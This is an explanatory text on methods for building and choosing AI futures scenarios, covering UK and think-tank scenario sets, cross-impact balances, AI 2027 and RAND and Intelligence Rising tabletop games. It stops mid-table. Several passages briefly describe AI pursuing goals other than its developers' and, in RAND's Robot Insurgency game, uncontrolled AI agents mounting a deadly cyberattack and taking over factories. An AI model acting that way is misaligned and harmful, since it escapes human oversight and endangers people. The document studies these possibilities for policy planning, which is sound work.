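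Grouping 27 uncertainties into five also brings back a defect of the two-axis method, because it assumes that everything in a group moves together. For example, at one end of the access scale, large technology companies own most AI, and data and chips are in short supply. But a few companies might dominate even if chips are plentiful. Any grouping makes this kind of assumption, but planners have to group the uncertainties somehow, because if each of the 27 could go two ways independently, there would be about 134 million combinations.

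### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) split one of these groups. It first counted AI's effect on jobs as part of how widely people use AI, but made labour displacement a separate, sixth uncertainty after reviewers objected.

The change lets the office describe two worlds in which AI is equally capable and widely used but affects workers differently. In one, Augmented Growth, labour displacement scores 2. Most firms use AI to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In the other, Transformation Economy, displacement scores 4, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

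The team also moved limits on computing power and data from "access" to "capability", where they have a more direct effect. It renamed "access" to "distribution" and "safety" to "security", and rewrote the evidence behind every uncertainty.

The new set still has five scenarios, ends in 2030 and assumes no action by the UK government. The team reviewed its original uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions. Six uncertainties with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, but four of the five new scenarios are successors to scenarios from 2023, so the earlier choices still shape the set.

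Augmented Growth is the exception. It has the highest scores for security and cooperation, so it partly fills the gap the office had left on purpose.

The office also corrected an inconsistency in AI Disrupts the Workforce, the predecessor of Transformation Economy. It raised the scenario's score for use from 3 to 5 because a great many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace so many workers. A check that compares only the extremes would miss this problem because 3 is a middle score.

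Another change left the set without a future in which the most advanced AI is widely available. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into a scenario called Take-Off because both involved AI that does not share its developers' goals. But in the older scenario the most capable AI was open to everyone, while in Take-Off the United States controls access to it. Open Frontier, the only scenario in the new set with the top score for distribution, has the lowest score for capability.

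The office itself points out another gap. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, although legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this. Very capable AI that spreads slowly is close to the future that Kapoor and colleagues expect.

Planners can also exclude possibilities by where they set the ends of a scale. In the 2026 UK scenarios, even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than what existed in mid-2026. Hobbs and colleagues, whose paper came out four months earlier, considered a near-complete halt in progress plausible. AI has improved since October 2025, when their evidence ends, so a halt would now begin at a higher level, but the UK scenarios do not include one. A policy that works in the slowest UK scenario could still fail if progress stopped.

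### How filters shape a set

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applied morphological analysis on a larger scale. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other.

CFG set aside factors it considered upstream, which mattered mainly as causes of the core ones, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. It also set aside factors it considered downstream, such as job losses, which it thought depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This reduces the problem of correlated axes, but it can hide real differences. For example, the UK's two scenarios with equally capable AI but different effects on jobs would look much the same on CFG's list.

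Each of the nine remaining factors is a yes-or-no question.

| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably completes common office tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
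| Narrow US lead | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| US-China race | Both governments have launched very large projects to outpace each other |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, agree to binding limits on advanced AI |

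The thresholds make the factors clearer than the broad scales in the UK sets, but they also hide partial outcomes. In the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, for instance, the EU and several allied countries share safety standards for the most capable systems. On CFG's list this counts as no agreement, just as open hostility would.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG looked at the questions in pairs and triplets and discarded combinations of answers it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. Only inconsistency is a matter of logic. CFG describes four of its filters, and each depends on an assumption a reader could dispute.

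CFG assumed that the US and China would not enter an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research. It reasoned that AI would not become a national security priority without the rapid gains from that automation. But governments can race towards something that does not exist yet. The US built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, which also comes close to what CFG ruled out, AI progress slows, but the world has largely split into US and Chinese spheres of influence, and conflict in East Asia limits the supply of computing power.

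CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted fewer scenarios, "not because it is unlikely." This is a problem for an official deciding whether to restrict open models, because the scenarios show the harm a restriction might prevent but leave out the world in which it would sacrifice the benefits of open models without preventing any harm. CFG's account of this filter is also confused, since the pair of answers it lists combines open models with inadequate guardrails, which is the opposite of the case it says it dropped.

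Another of the filters involves three factors, so checking only pairs would have missed it. CFG ruled out futures that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement. The first two contradict each other if the front-runner is American, because a company that is a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. But they are compatible if the front-runner is Chinese, because a US developer that is behind is less than a year ahead. By CFG's definitions, the filter therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead and there is no safety agreement. CFG may not have intended this. In explaining the filter, it describes the narrow lead as at least a year, which contradicts its definition of less than a year.

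The remaining filter removed futures with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment. CFG argued that alignment is less critical when AI is less capable. That is a reason to ignore the alignment question in futures without automated AI research. But removing the combination, taken literally, means that whenever AI research is not automated, somebody has found a way to align even AI that people can no longer supervise.

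Together, these four filters reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Half of the original combinations have no automated AI research, compared with only 42 (20 percent) of those that remain. Two of the filters exclude only futures without automated research, so they shift the set towards rapid progress before anyone selects a scenario.

CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, each covering combinations with similar stories. It used judgement rather than a formula, starting with the situations it considered most important, such as conflict between the US and China. If changing another factor made little difference to decisions, CFG did not give that variation its own scenario.

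Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then gave feedback on drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some suggested that rival countries might settle into a long standoff instead. CFG wrote an ending for each possibility. It also asked the experts what was missing, although they were still responding to drafts, as the OECD's experts were in 2023.

The final set of five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* ranges from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, and several scenarios have two endings. CFG says it chose them to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. These are reasonable aims, but applying them takes judgment, so the five scenarios are not the result of a purely logical process.

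### Cross-impact balances

A pairwise check tests only whether two states can exist together. Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, add a stricter test of whether the rest of the scenario would put pressure on either state to change.

According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts first list the main variables in a system and the states each can take. They then record in a matrix how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other state, using published research, expert opinion or their own estimates.

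The example below uses three drivers: AI progress, security and global cooperation. A positive number means the state on the left promotes the state at the top, and a negative number means the left state inhibits the top one. Most of the signs follow the Government Office for Science's 2026 notes on how its uncertainties affect each other, but the numbers are only illustrative.

| State | Effect on fast progress | Effect on strong security | Effect on high cooperation |
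|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | −2 | −2 |
| Slow progress | | +1 | +1 |
| Strong security | 0 | | 0 |
| Weak security | 0 | | +1 |
| High cooperation | −1 | +3 | |
| Low cooperation | +1 | −2 | |

Fast progress, for example, makes strong security less likely because safety measures tend to lag behind what AI can do. Weak security makes cooperation somewhat more likely, since accidents can persuade governments to work together. Each driver has only two states, so the effect on the opposite state is the same number with the sign reversed. Fast progress has an effect of −2 on strong security and therefore +2 on weak security.

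To test a combination, the analyst takes each driver in turn and adds up the effects of the other two on each of its possible states. These totals are called impact sums. The combination is self-consistent if no driver has a state with a higher impact sum than the state it is in.

The combination of fast progress, strong security and high cooperation, which many governments would welcome, is not self-consistent. Strong security gets −2 from fast progress and +3 from high cooperation. Its impact sum of +1 is higher than weak security's −1, so it passes. High cooperation gets −2 from fast progress and 0 from strong security. Its sum of −2 is lower than low cooperation's +2, so it fails. Fast progress also fails, because high cooperation works against it.

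The combination of fast progress, weak security and low cooperation passes, because each state scores higher than its alternative. Fast progress has a sum of +1. Weak security has a sum of +4, because both fast progress and low cooperation promote it. Low cooperation has a sum of +1, since fast progress promotes it by 2 and weak security inhibits it by 1. The combination describes a vicious circle in which rivalry speeds up AI, and faster AI weakens security and increases the rivalry. Accidents push governments towards cooperation, but not strongly enough to break the circle.

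The combination of slow progress, strong security and high cooperation also passes, with sums of +1, +4 and +1. The other five combinations fail. A pairwise check might have kept all eight, because no two of the states are impossible together.

The calculation is easy for three drivers but not for many. A similar matrix for CFG's nine factors would need 144 numbers, and one for the UK's six five-point scales would need 750. Researchers at ZIRIUS's Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab in Stuttgart maintain ScenarioWizard, a program that does the calculations, but people still have to supply the numbers.

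A single disputed number can change the result. The Government Office for Science notes that highly capable AI could set off an arms race, but could also mobilise countries to cooperate. Suppose the analyst takes the second view and changes the effect of fast progress on high cooperation from −2 to +1. The vicious circle now fails because high cooperation has an impact sum of +2. This removes the most dangerous stable future from the set and leaves only slow progress with strong security and high cooperation. Analysts should therefore try several reasonable values for uncertain numbers and keep any combination that passes with some of them.

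A combination that fails the consistency test can still occur. The test selects for stable futures, but an unstable combination can last for years before the pressures within it cause a change. In the original example, the combination of fast progress, strong security and low cooperation fails because security would eventually weaken. But the world could be in that state in 2030, and governments would still have time to prevent the decline. Planners who keep only self-consistent combinations would not prepare for that situation.

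## Choosing a few scenarios from many

Even a strict consistency check usually leaves more combinations than planners can use, and most exercises end with three to six scenarios. One reason, according to *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022), is that people find it difficult to compare many scenarios that differ in kind.

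Time is another reason to choose only a few scenarios. Suppose the ministry officials want to discuss how each of eight policies would fare in each scenario, and each discussion takes ten minutes. Five scenarios would require 40 discussions, which would take nearly seven hours. The 13 combinations that survived the British consistency check in 2023 would take more than 17 hours.

A small set omits futures that nobody has found anything wrong with. The British team left out eight combinations that had passed the same check as the five it kept. Yet adding scenarios brings diminishing returns. Carlsen and Talebian found that the scenario sets they assessed were fairly diverse, but they point to a trade-off between covering more possible futures and avoiding scenarios that largely repeat others.

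### Distance between scenarios

One way to detect repetition is to count the uncertainties on which two scenarios differ, which gives the distance between them. The British set has five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and cooperation). If each can be either low or high, there are 32 combinations. Two scenarios that differ only on cooperation are at distance one.

Each scenario reaches six combinations within one change: itself and the five that differ from it in a single uncertainty. Five scenarios can reach at most 26 of the 32 combinations, rather than 30, because no more than four scenarios can have groups of six that don't overlap. A team would need seven scenarios to reach all 32.

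Two scenarios, one with everything low and the other with everything high, are as far apart as possible. Measured by the number of changes, they also come close to all 32 combinations. Each combination has at most two highs or at most two lows, so it is within two changes of one of these extremes.

They would still be a poor set. In the British scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI is very capable and open to everyone, with poor safety, little use and little cooperation. This scenario differs in only two ways from the one in which everything is low, but an official who had prepared for weak AI controlled by a few companies would not be ready for powerful AI that anyone could run.

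The measure fails here because it counts every change equally and doesn't account for how uncertainties interact. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties, and the two extreme scenarios contain only 20 of them. Neither extreme, for example, combines high capability with low safety, the pair that worries many people most. Six is the smallest number of scenarios that can include all 40 pairs.

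### What each selection rule favours

Experts voted on the British combinations. A vote favours futures that many people find interesting or credible, but people usually judge each future separately. If most voters worry about the same danger, the chosen futures may be very similar, and a future that worries only three experts out of twenty may be left out. Voters may also prefer futures that seem feasible, as groups do when they select ideas after brainstorming.

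Grouping combinations into archetypes, as the Centre for Future Generations did, favours stories that fit many combinations. This works well when the differences within a group don't matter to the reader. But an unusual combination also has to go into a group, and the group's story may leave out what made it unusual.

A computer can instead compare possible sets of scenarios and choose the one whose two most similar scenarios differ the most. This rule prevents a team from writing five versions of one accident. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes software that searches for diverse sets. The agricultural research partnership CGIAR used this software for regional scenarios on food security and environmental change.

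People do not reliably choose diverse scenarios without such help. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found that the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were not as diverse as they could have been.

Maximising distance favours unusual combinations, and if the measure also counts how far apart two scores are on a scale, it favours the ends of the scale over the middle. Another defect, noted by Seeve and Vilkkumaa, is that the chosen scenarios may leave out some states. If AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, a very diverse set might still have no scenario in which it stalls.

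Seeve and Vilkkumaa therefore look for the smallest set of scenarios that includes every state at least once. When several sets qualify, they choose the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible. They describe a project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, a network of public bodies that keeps vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis. The project had ten uncertainties with four states each, or 1,048,576 combinations. Consultants rated each pair of states for consistency from −3 to 3, and the client helped revise the ratings. A program then kept the 10,000 combinations with the highest average ratings.

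Covering all 40 states required at least four scenarios, because a scenario normally includes only one state of each uncertainty, and the program could have done it with four. But the client wanted five, including some with states that might not have appeared in any of the 10,000 combinations. The project group chose the five itself, using an interactive chart of the combinations.

Choosing scenarios that together cover every state of each uncertainty is a sensible minimum, but it is a weak test when each uncertainty has only two states. The two extremes in the British example would pass it.

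The remaining rule is to choose scenarios by their effect on the decision. Suppose the ministry is considering whether to build its own computing centre. Two scenarios might differ on jobs, safety and public trust, yet both make the centre worth building. A pair that differs only in whether foreign suppliers remain reliable is more useful if it leads to opposite decisions, even though its scenarios are more alike.

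This rule favours futures in which a plan's success is in doubt, and it ties the set to one decision. Officials who later reuse the scenarios to plan school courses may find nothing in them relevant to schools. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to reduce this problem by selecting scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and also cover a diverse range of futures.

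### Scenario discovery

Planners normally write scenarios and then test a policy in them. In scenario discovery, analysts first test the policy in a great many simulated futures, then write scenarios about the conditions in which it fails. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied an early version to water management in California, and Bryant and Lempert set out the method in 2010. A "scenario" here is broader than a single course of events. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe it as a set of future states of the world in which a policy misses its goals.

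Suppose a government plans to test every high-risk AI system before release and wants no developer to wait more than six months. Analysts build a simulation of the inspection office and run it in 1,000 futures, varying the number of systems, the hours each test takes and how often inspectors resign. They count a future as a failure if any developer waits too long, and they find 200 failures.

The analysts next need a simple description of what the failures have in common. They usually find one with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one extreme, such as the 5 percent with the fewest new systems. At each step it makes the cut that most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining futures. The method is called "patient" because the cuts are small, and analysts can set their size,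 as *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains.

After nearly thirty cuts, perhaps 240 futures remain, all with a rapid rise in the number of systems and very long tests. If 180 of them are failures, the description covers 90 percent of all failures, and 75 percent of the futures that fit it are failures. Further cuts might leave 120 futures, 108 of them failures. Then 90 percent of the futures that fit the description would be failures, but it would cover only 54 percent of all failures. The analysts choose a compromise and write the scenario, in which a flood of complicated systems overwhelms the inspectors. They leave resignations out of the scenario's definition because resignations made little difference.

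An alternative algorithm, CART, sorts futures with a branching series of questions. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* notes that CART often does better on both measures, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western United States, used the method to compare plans for operating two large Colorado River reservoirs after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the analysis, which was part of a draft environmental impact statement. The bureau combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures for each plan, running from 2027 to 2060.

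One goal was to keep Lake Powell's surface above 3,500 feet every month, which is ten feet above the minimum for generating hydropower. The bureau tested 15 statistics about the river, such as its flow in the driest year and in the wettest decade. For each statistic, it used PRIM to find a threshold at which about 90 percent of the futures predicted to meet the goal did so. The bureau then kept the statistic that best predicted failure.

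Under a plan called Supply Driven, the lake was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The Bureau of Reclamation could therefore conclude, without any agreement on the probability of another such drought, that the plan would probably miss its goal unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

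The bureau had long records of the river's flow, an established simulation of the reservoirs and a goal that it could measure in feet. To use the method for AI policy, a government would need a policy precise enough to simulate, a measurable definition of failure and a model for estimating whether the policy would fail under uncertainties such as AI progress. There are few trusted models of this kind. Analysts can simulate a queue of systems awaiting inspection fairly well, but they have little evidence for checking a simulation of how rival governments would react to an intelligence explosion.

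*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues that designing policies to perform well in thousands of scenarios makes more sense than preparing extensively for one to three. Its cheapest proposal is to build a software model of the parts of the system that interest many AI governance groups. This is a reasonable place to start, but a bad model can produce thousands of scenarios as easily as a good one, and the large number may make its results seem more reliable than they are.

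A team without a model can do a rough version by hand. It could judge whether a policy would succeed in each of the 13 consistent British combinations, then look for what the failures have in common. The result would depend on the team's assumptions, but it would at least connect the choice of scenarios to a decision.

Neither version can find a cause of failure that people have left out. If the inspection model has no variable for a cyberattack on the office, none of the scenarios it produces will involve one.

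### Unlikely and unwelcome futures

Planners tend to leave out extreme futures even when they have thought of them. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, blame this partly on the usual method, which builds each scenario as a chain of causes starting in the present and so excludes shocks with no visible cause. Organisations also have reasons to avoid considering unwelcome futures, because preparing for them costs money now and nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster that never happened. Wright and Goodwin doubt that airlines would have paid to armour their cockpit doors before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

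Wright and Goodwin point out that any detailed scenario, even an ordinary one, has an infinitesimal chance of happening exactly as written. Planners often justify leaving out an extreme future by calling it too unlikely, but the same reasoning would exclude the ordinary scenarios. A fairer comparison is between the broad kinds of future that the scenarios represent, some of which are much less likely than others.

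Wright and Goodwin suggest finding extremes worth considering by working backwards from an organisation's objectives. Suppose the ministry wants public services to keep running, and officials think the worst plausible failure of an AI supplier would interrupt them for two days. The facilitator asks what could cause an interruption of two weeks. One official suggests that the supplier could go bankrupt, and another suggests that the supplier's government could ban exports. The facilitator then asks about two months, and keeps extending the interruption until nobody can think of a plausible cause. The officials write down why no cause seems plausible.

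A premortem may help here. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already happened.

The case against extreme scenarios is that they take time from ones people can use, since each scenario in a set of five takes up a fifth of the discussion. Employees of a British defence company sometimes proposed meteor strikes or alien invasions in exercises that one of the two researchers ran. Such a scenario could take up an afternoon without helping anyone choose between policies, and could make managers take the others less seriously. But an audience's disbelief is a poor reason to drop a scenario, as NASA's rejected scenarios about commercial spaceflight showed.

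Extreme scenarios can also make plans too expensive. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, a study of how many vehicles an army should buy, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) warn that planning for the worst case can overestimate what the army needs. Wright and Goodwin accept that no organisation can prepare for every scenario, and recommend listing shocks separately, as crisis managers do, and responding with flexibility, diversification and insurance.

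*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly recommends that governments favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures and add low-cost protection against the most severe ones. The ministry could list twenty shocks, without writing a story for any of them, and look for cheap measures that help with several. For instance, the ability to pay benefits for a month without AI would help whether a bankruptcy, an export ban or a cyberattack had cut off the supplier.

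An extreme future should have a full scenario, not just a place on a list, if it would change which policy is best, even when most participants think it unlikely. For example, if AI progress stopped completely, a computing centre built for much larger models might be a waste of money, and no cheap precaution would prevent that.

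## Detailed timelines and role-playing games

A chosen scenario is often little more than an end state, such as a row of scores or a sentence about who controls AI. Planners still have to work out how the world could get there. They can write a timeline, period by period, or run a role-playing game to see what people do when they play the governments and companies involved.

### Working a future out step by step

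A one-paragraph sketch can hide a step that doesn't work. Suppose a planner writes that AI will make AI research 100 times as fast, so the cost of training a certain kind of model, which has been halving every year, will halve about every four days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. Costs would halve five to ten times and then level off, but the sketch leaves out this plateau.

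*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a long story with dated events in which AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. The story centers on two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

Writing out each period can also reveal connections between events. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's own AI has made its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. A year earlier, the worst thing a spy could have stolen was a research secret, but now a rival that steals the model can speed up its own research by nearly half. China's intelligence agencies think they can do this only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They must either steal the current model or wait for a better one that they may be unable to steal. A planner who listed "AI speeds up research" and "China tries to catch up" as separate drivers could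 easily have missed this dilemma.

The team, from a research group called the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team was not aiming for a particular ending, but after finishing one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues, it added a more hopeful one in which the race slows down.

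The two endings separate in 2027, when warning signs suggest that the AI may not have the goals its developers intended. The team told Lawfare, a national security publication, that it would have shown a whole range of possibilities if it had unlimited time. With limited resources, it chose two that branch from a single point. Both endings therefore follow very rapid progress, one leading company and a close race with China, so together they cover much less than two separately chosen scenarios could. The team planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he hoped many other people would write their own.

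### How accurate AI 2027 has been

Unlike most scenario writers, the AI Futures Project was aiming for accuracy, so *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, and people can check it.

Kokotajlo had already written a shorter scenario that took less work, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. His team says that it got many things wrong but correctly predicted models that reason in steps, the use of more computing power to answer questions, broad controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. These successes are impressive, but the team chose which ones to list.

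The team has graded the newer scenario more systematically. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule. By July, a preliminary update had raised the 65 percent estimate to about 75 percent.

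The result depends on how one averages. The 65 percent figure comes from grouping similar predictions into categories. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse indicator. An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, lists evidence for and against each prediction on its own page.

Praise from people who had disagreed with the scenario is more convincing than the team's own grades. Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the team's models and concluded that AI would take longer to surpass human programmers, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

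The forecasts have also moved back and forth. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted towards FutureSearch's slower timelines during 2025, then returned to faster ones in early 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened slightly again. Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the scenario's mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.

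However, the grades so far cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. Up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027, and the team thought this stage could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Good predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence for either ending.

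A story also has to put each event on one date. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Its median estimates had been somewhat later, which readers could not have learned from the plot.

Other critics objected to the storytelling. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging. According to a critique discussed in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the resulting thriller about an arms race with China drowns out the argument about safety. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. The style matters because vivid stories tend to seem more probable.

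### Starting from a wanted future

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the two governments' intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

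The team calls this course of action Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it as what they think should happen, not what they expect to happen. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls it a wish list. Planners call this kind of story a normative scenario because it describes a future its writers want. Although the team does not expect governments to adopt the plan it recommends, it does predict what would happen if they did. A critic can therefore accept the plan's goal and still dispute those predictions.

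Larsen and colleagues use the story to test their own policy, a practice they call scenario scrutiny. The writer tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which a proposal succeeds. They think most AI policy proposals would fail this test, because the writer would discover that the proposal was less likely to work than it seemed or had worse side effects. They suspect that people rarely try it because testing their own ideas can be embarrassing and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little reward. They also compare Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond to superintelligence.

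A common way to build a normative scenario is backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working back to the present, asking at each stage what must already have happened. Suppose the ministry officials want everyone in 2035 to be able to appeal an AI system's benefits decision to an experienced human caseworker. A caseworker needs five years of ordinary cases to become good at appeals, so the last recruits must start by 2030. But the ministry plans to hand all ordinary cases to AI in 2028, so nobody who starts after that will get the experience. Working backwards lets the officials find this conflict while they can still change the plan, whereas if they had worked forward from today they might have seen only a gradual saving in staff costs.

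Normative scenarios can also add futures that a scenario set leaves out. The Government Office for Science deliberately excluded largely favourable futures from its 2023 set, and a ministry could add one by backcasting. Backcasting identifies what people would have to do to reach that future, but it doesn't show that they would do it.

A reader of the announcement, Csaba Tóth, made a similar point about Plan A. He praised its detail but thought it assumed that by 2028 political leaders would have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of competition with China. He also noticed that it covered many possibilities but not a US government takeover of the AI companies. His comment shows that writers can work out hundreds of details and still overlook a possibility that an outsider considers obvious, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

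### The parts of a tabletop exercise

A single writer has to invent every actor's decisions, but in a tabletop exercise a facilitator divides these decisions among participants, who play the actors and respond as events unfold. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier work to list the conditions that suit role-play. The outcome should depend on several people's interacting decisions, their options should be poorly understood, and many large organisations may have to work together. There should also be conflict and the prospect of large changes. Competition over advanced AI meets all these conditions.

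Avin and colleagues designed a game that became known as Intelligence Rising. By the time they described it, they had spent two years developing it and run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants.

In one version, eight players take the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each company has two players, so its leaders can disagree. In some games, people from rival organisations, such as the heads of the AI labs, formed alliances of their own.

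The early games had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate and then choose private and public actions. The facilitator decides what happens and announces the new state of the world. Some information stays hidden, so a president may suspect that a company is running a secret project but be unable to confirm it. Someone writing a timeline knows every secret, so they can easily forget how differently people act without that knowledge.

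Every game also needs a way to decide whether an action succeeds. In the early games the facilitator decided, sometimes using random numbers, so the outcome depended heavily on one person's understanding of the world. The later version has a technology tree, a chart showing which technologies players must develop before attempting more advanced ones. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI talent and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project.

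A designer can turn a game about slow progress into one about rapid progress by changing one number in a rule like this. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that assigns four units of talent has a 52 percent chance of success each turn. If a five also counts, its chance rises to 80 percent.

The last part is the debrief, in which the facilitator reveals what was secret and players discuss how well they achieved their role's goals and what surprised them. They also record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial because it challenges the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

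RAND uses a simpler format for its Day After AGI games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 people that require no preparation. In the reported runs, participants played senior officials advising the US president, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. Notetakers recorded which questions the players struggled with and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

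The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories. The organisers write both turns in advance, so the players' first decisions do not change what happens next. At the end, players reconsider those decisions. Some groups also backcast, but from an unwanted future, asking what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

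### What the players add

RAND ran the game Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could not do all of these at once, so the players asked for a faster way to identify an attacker.

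In another RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players disagreed about how much time they had because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. In a game about biological threats, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning.

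The largest of these reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has.

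The organisers built the 26 games around an economy that AI was disrupting, so the players' agreement about disruption isn't strong evidence. Their doubts about existing safety nets are more informative, because the premise didn't specify whether those programmes would be adequate.

The same problem affects Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on facilitators' experiences of 43 games over four years. They report that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, that company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that AI could change very quickly. The designers had built some of these dynamics into the game.

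| Recurring result | What the designers supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly in Intelligence Rising | A compressed timeline and a chart of ever more advanced technologies | Which technologies to develop |
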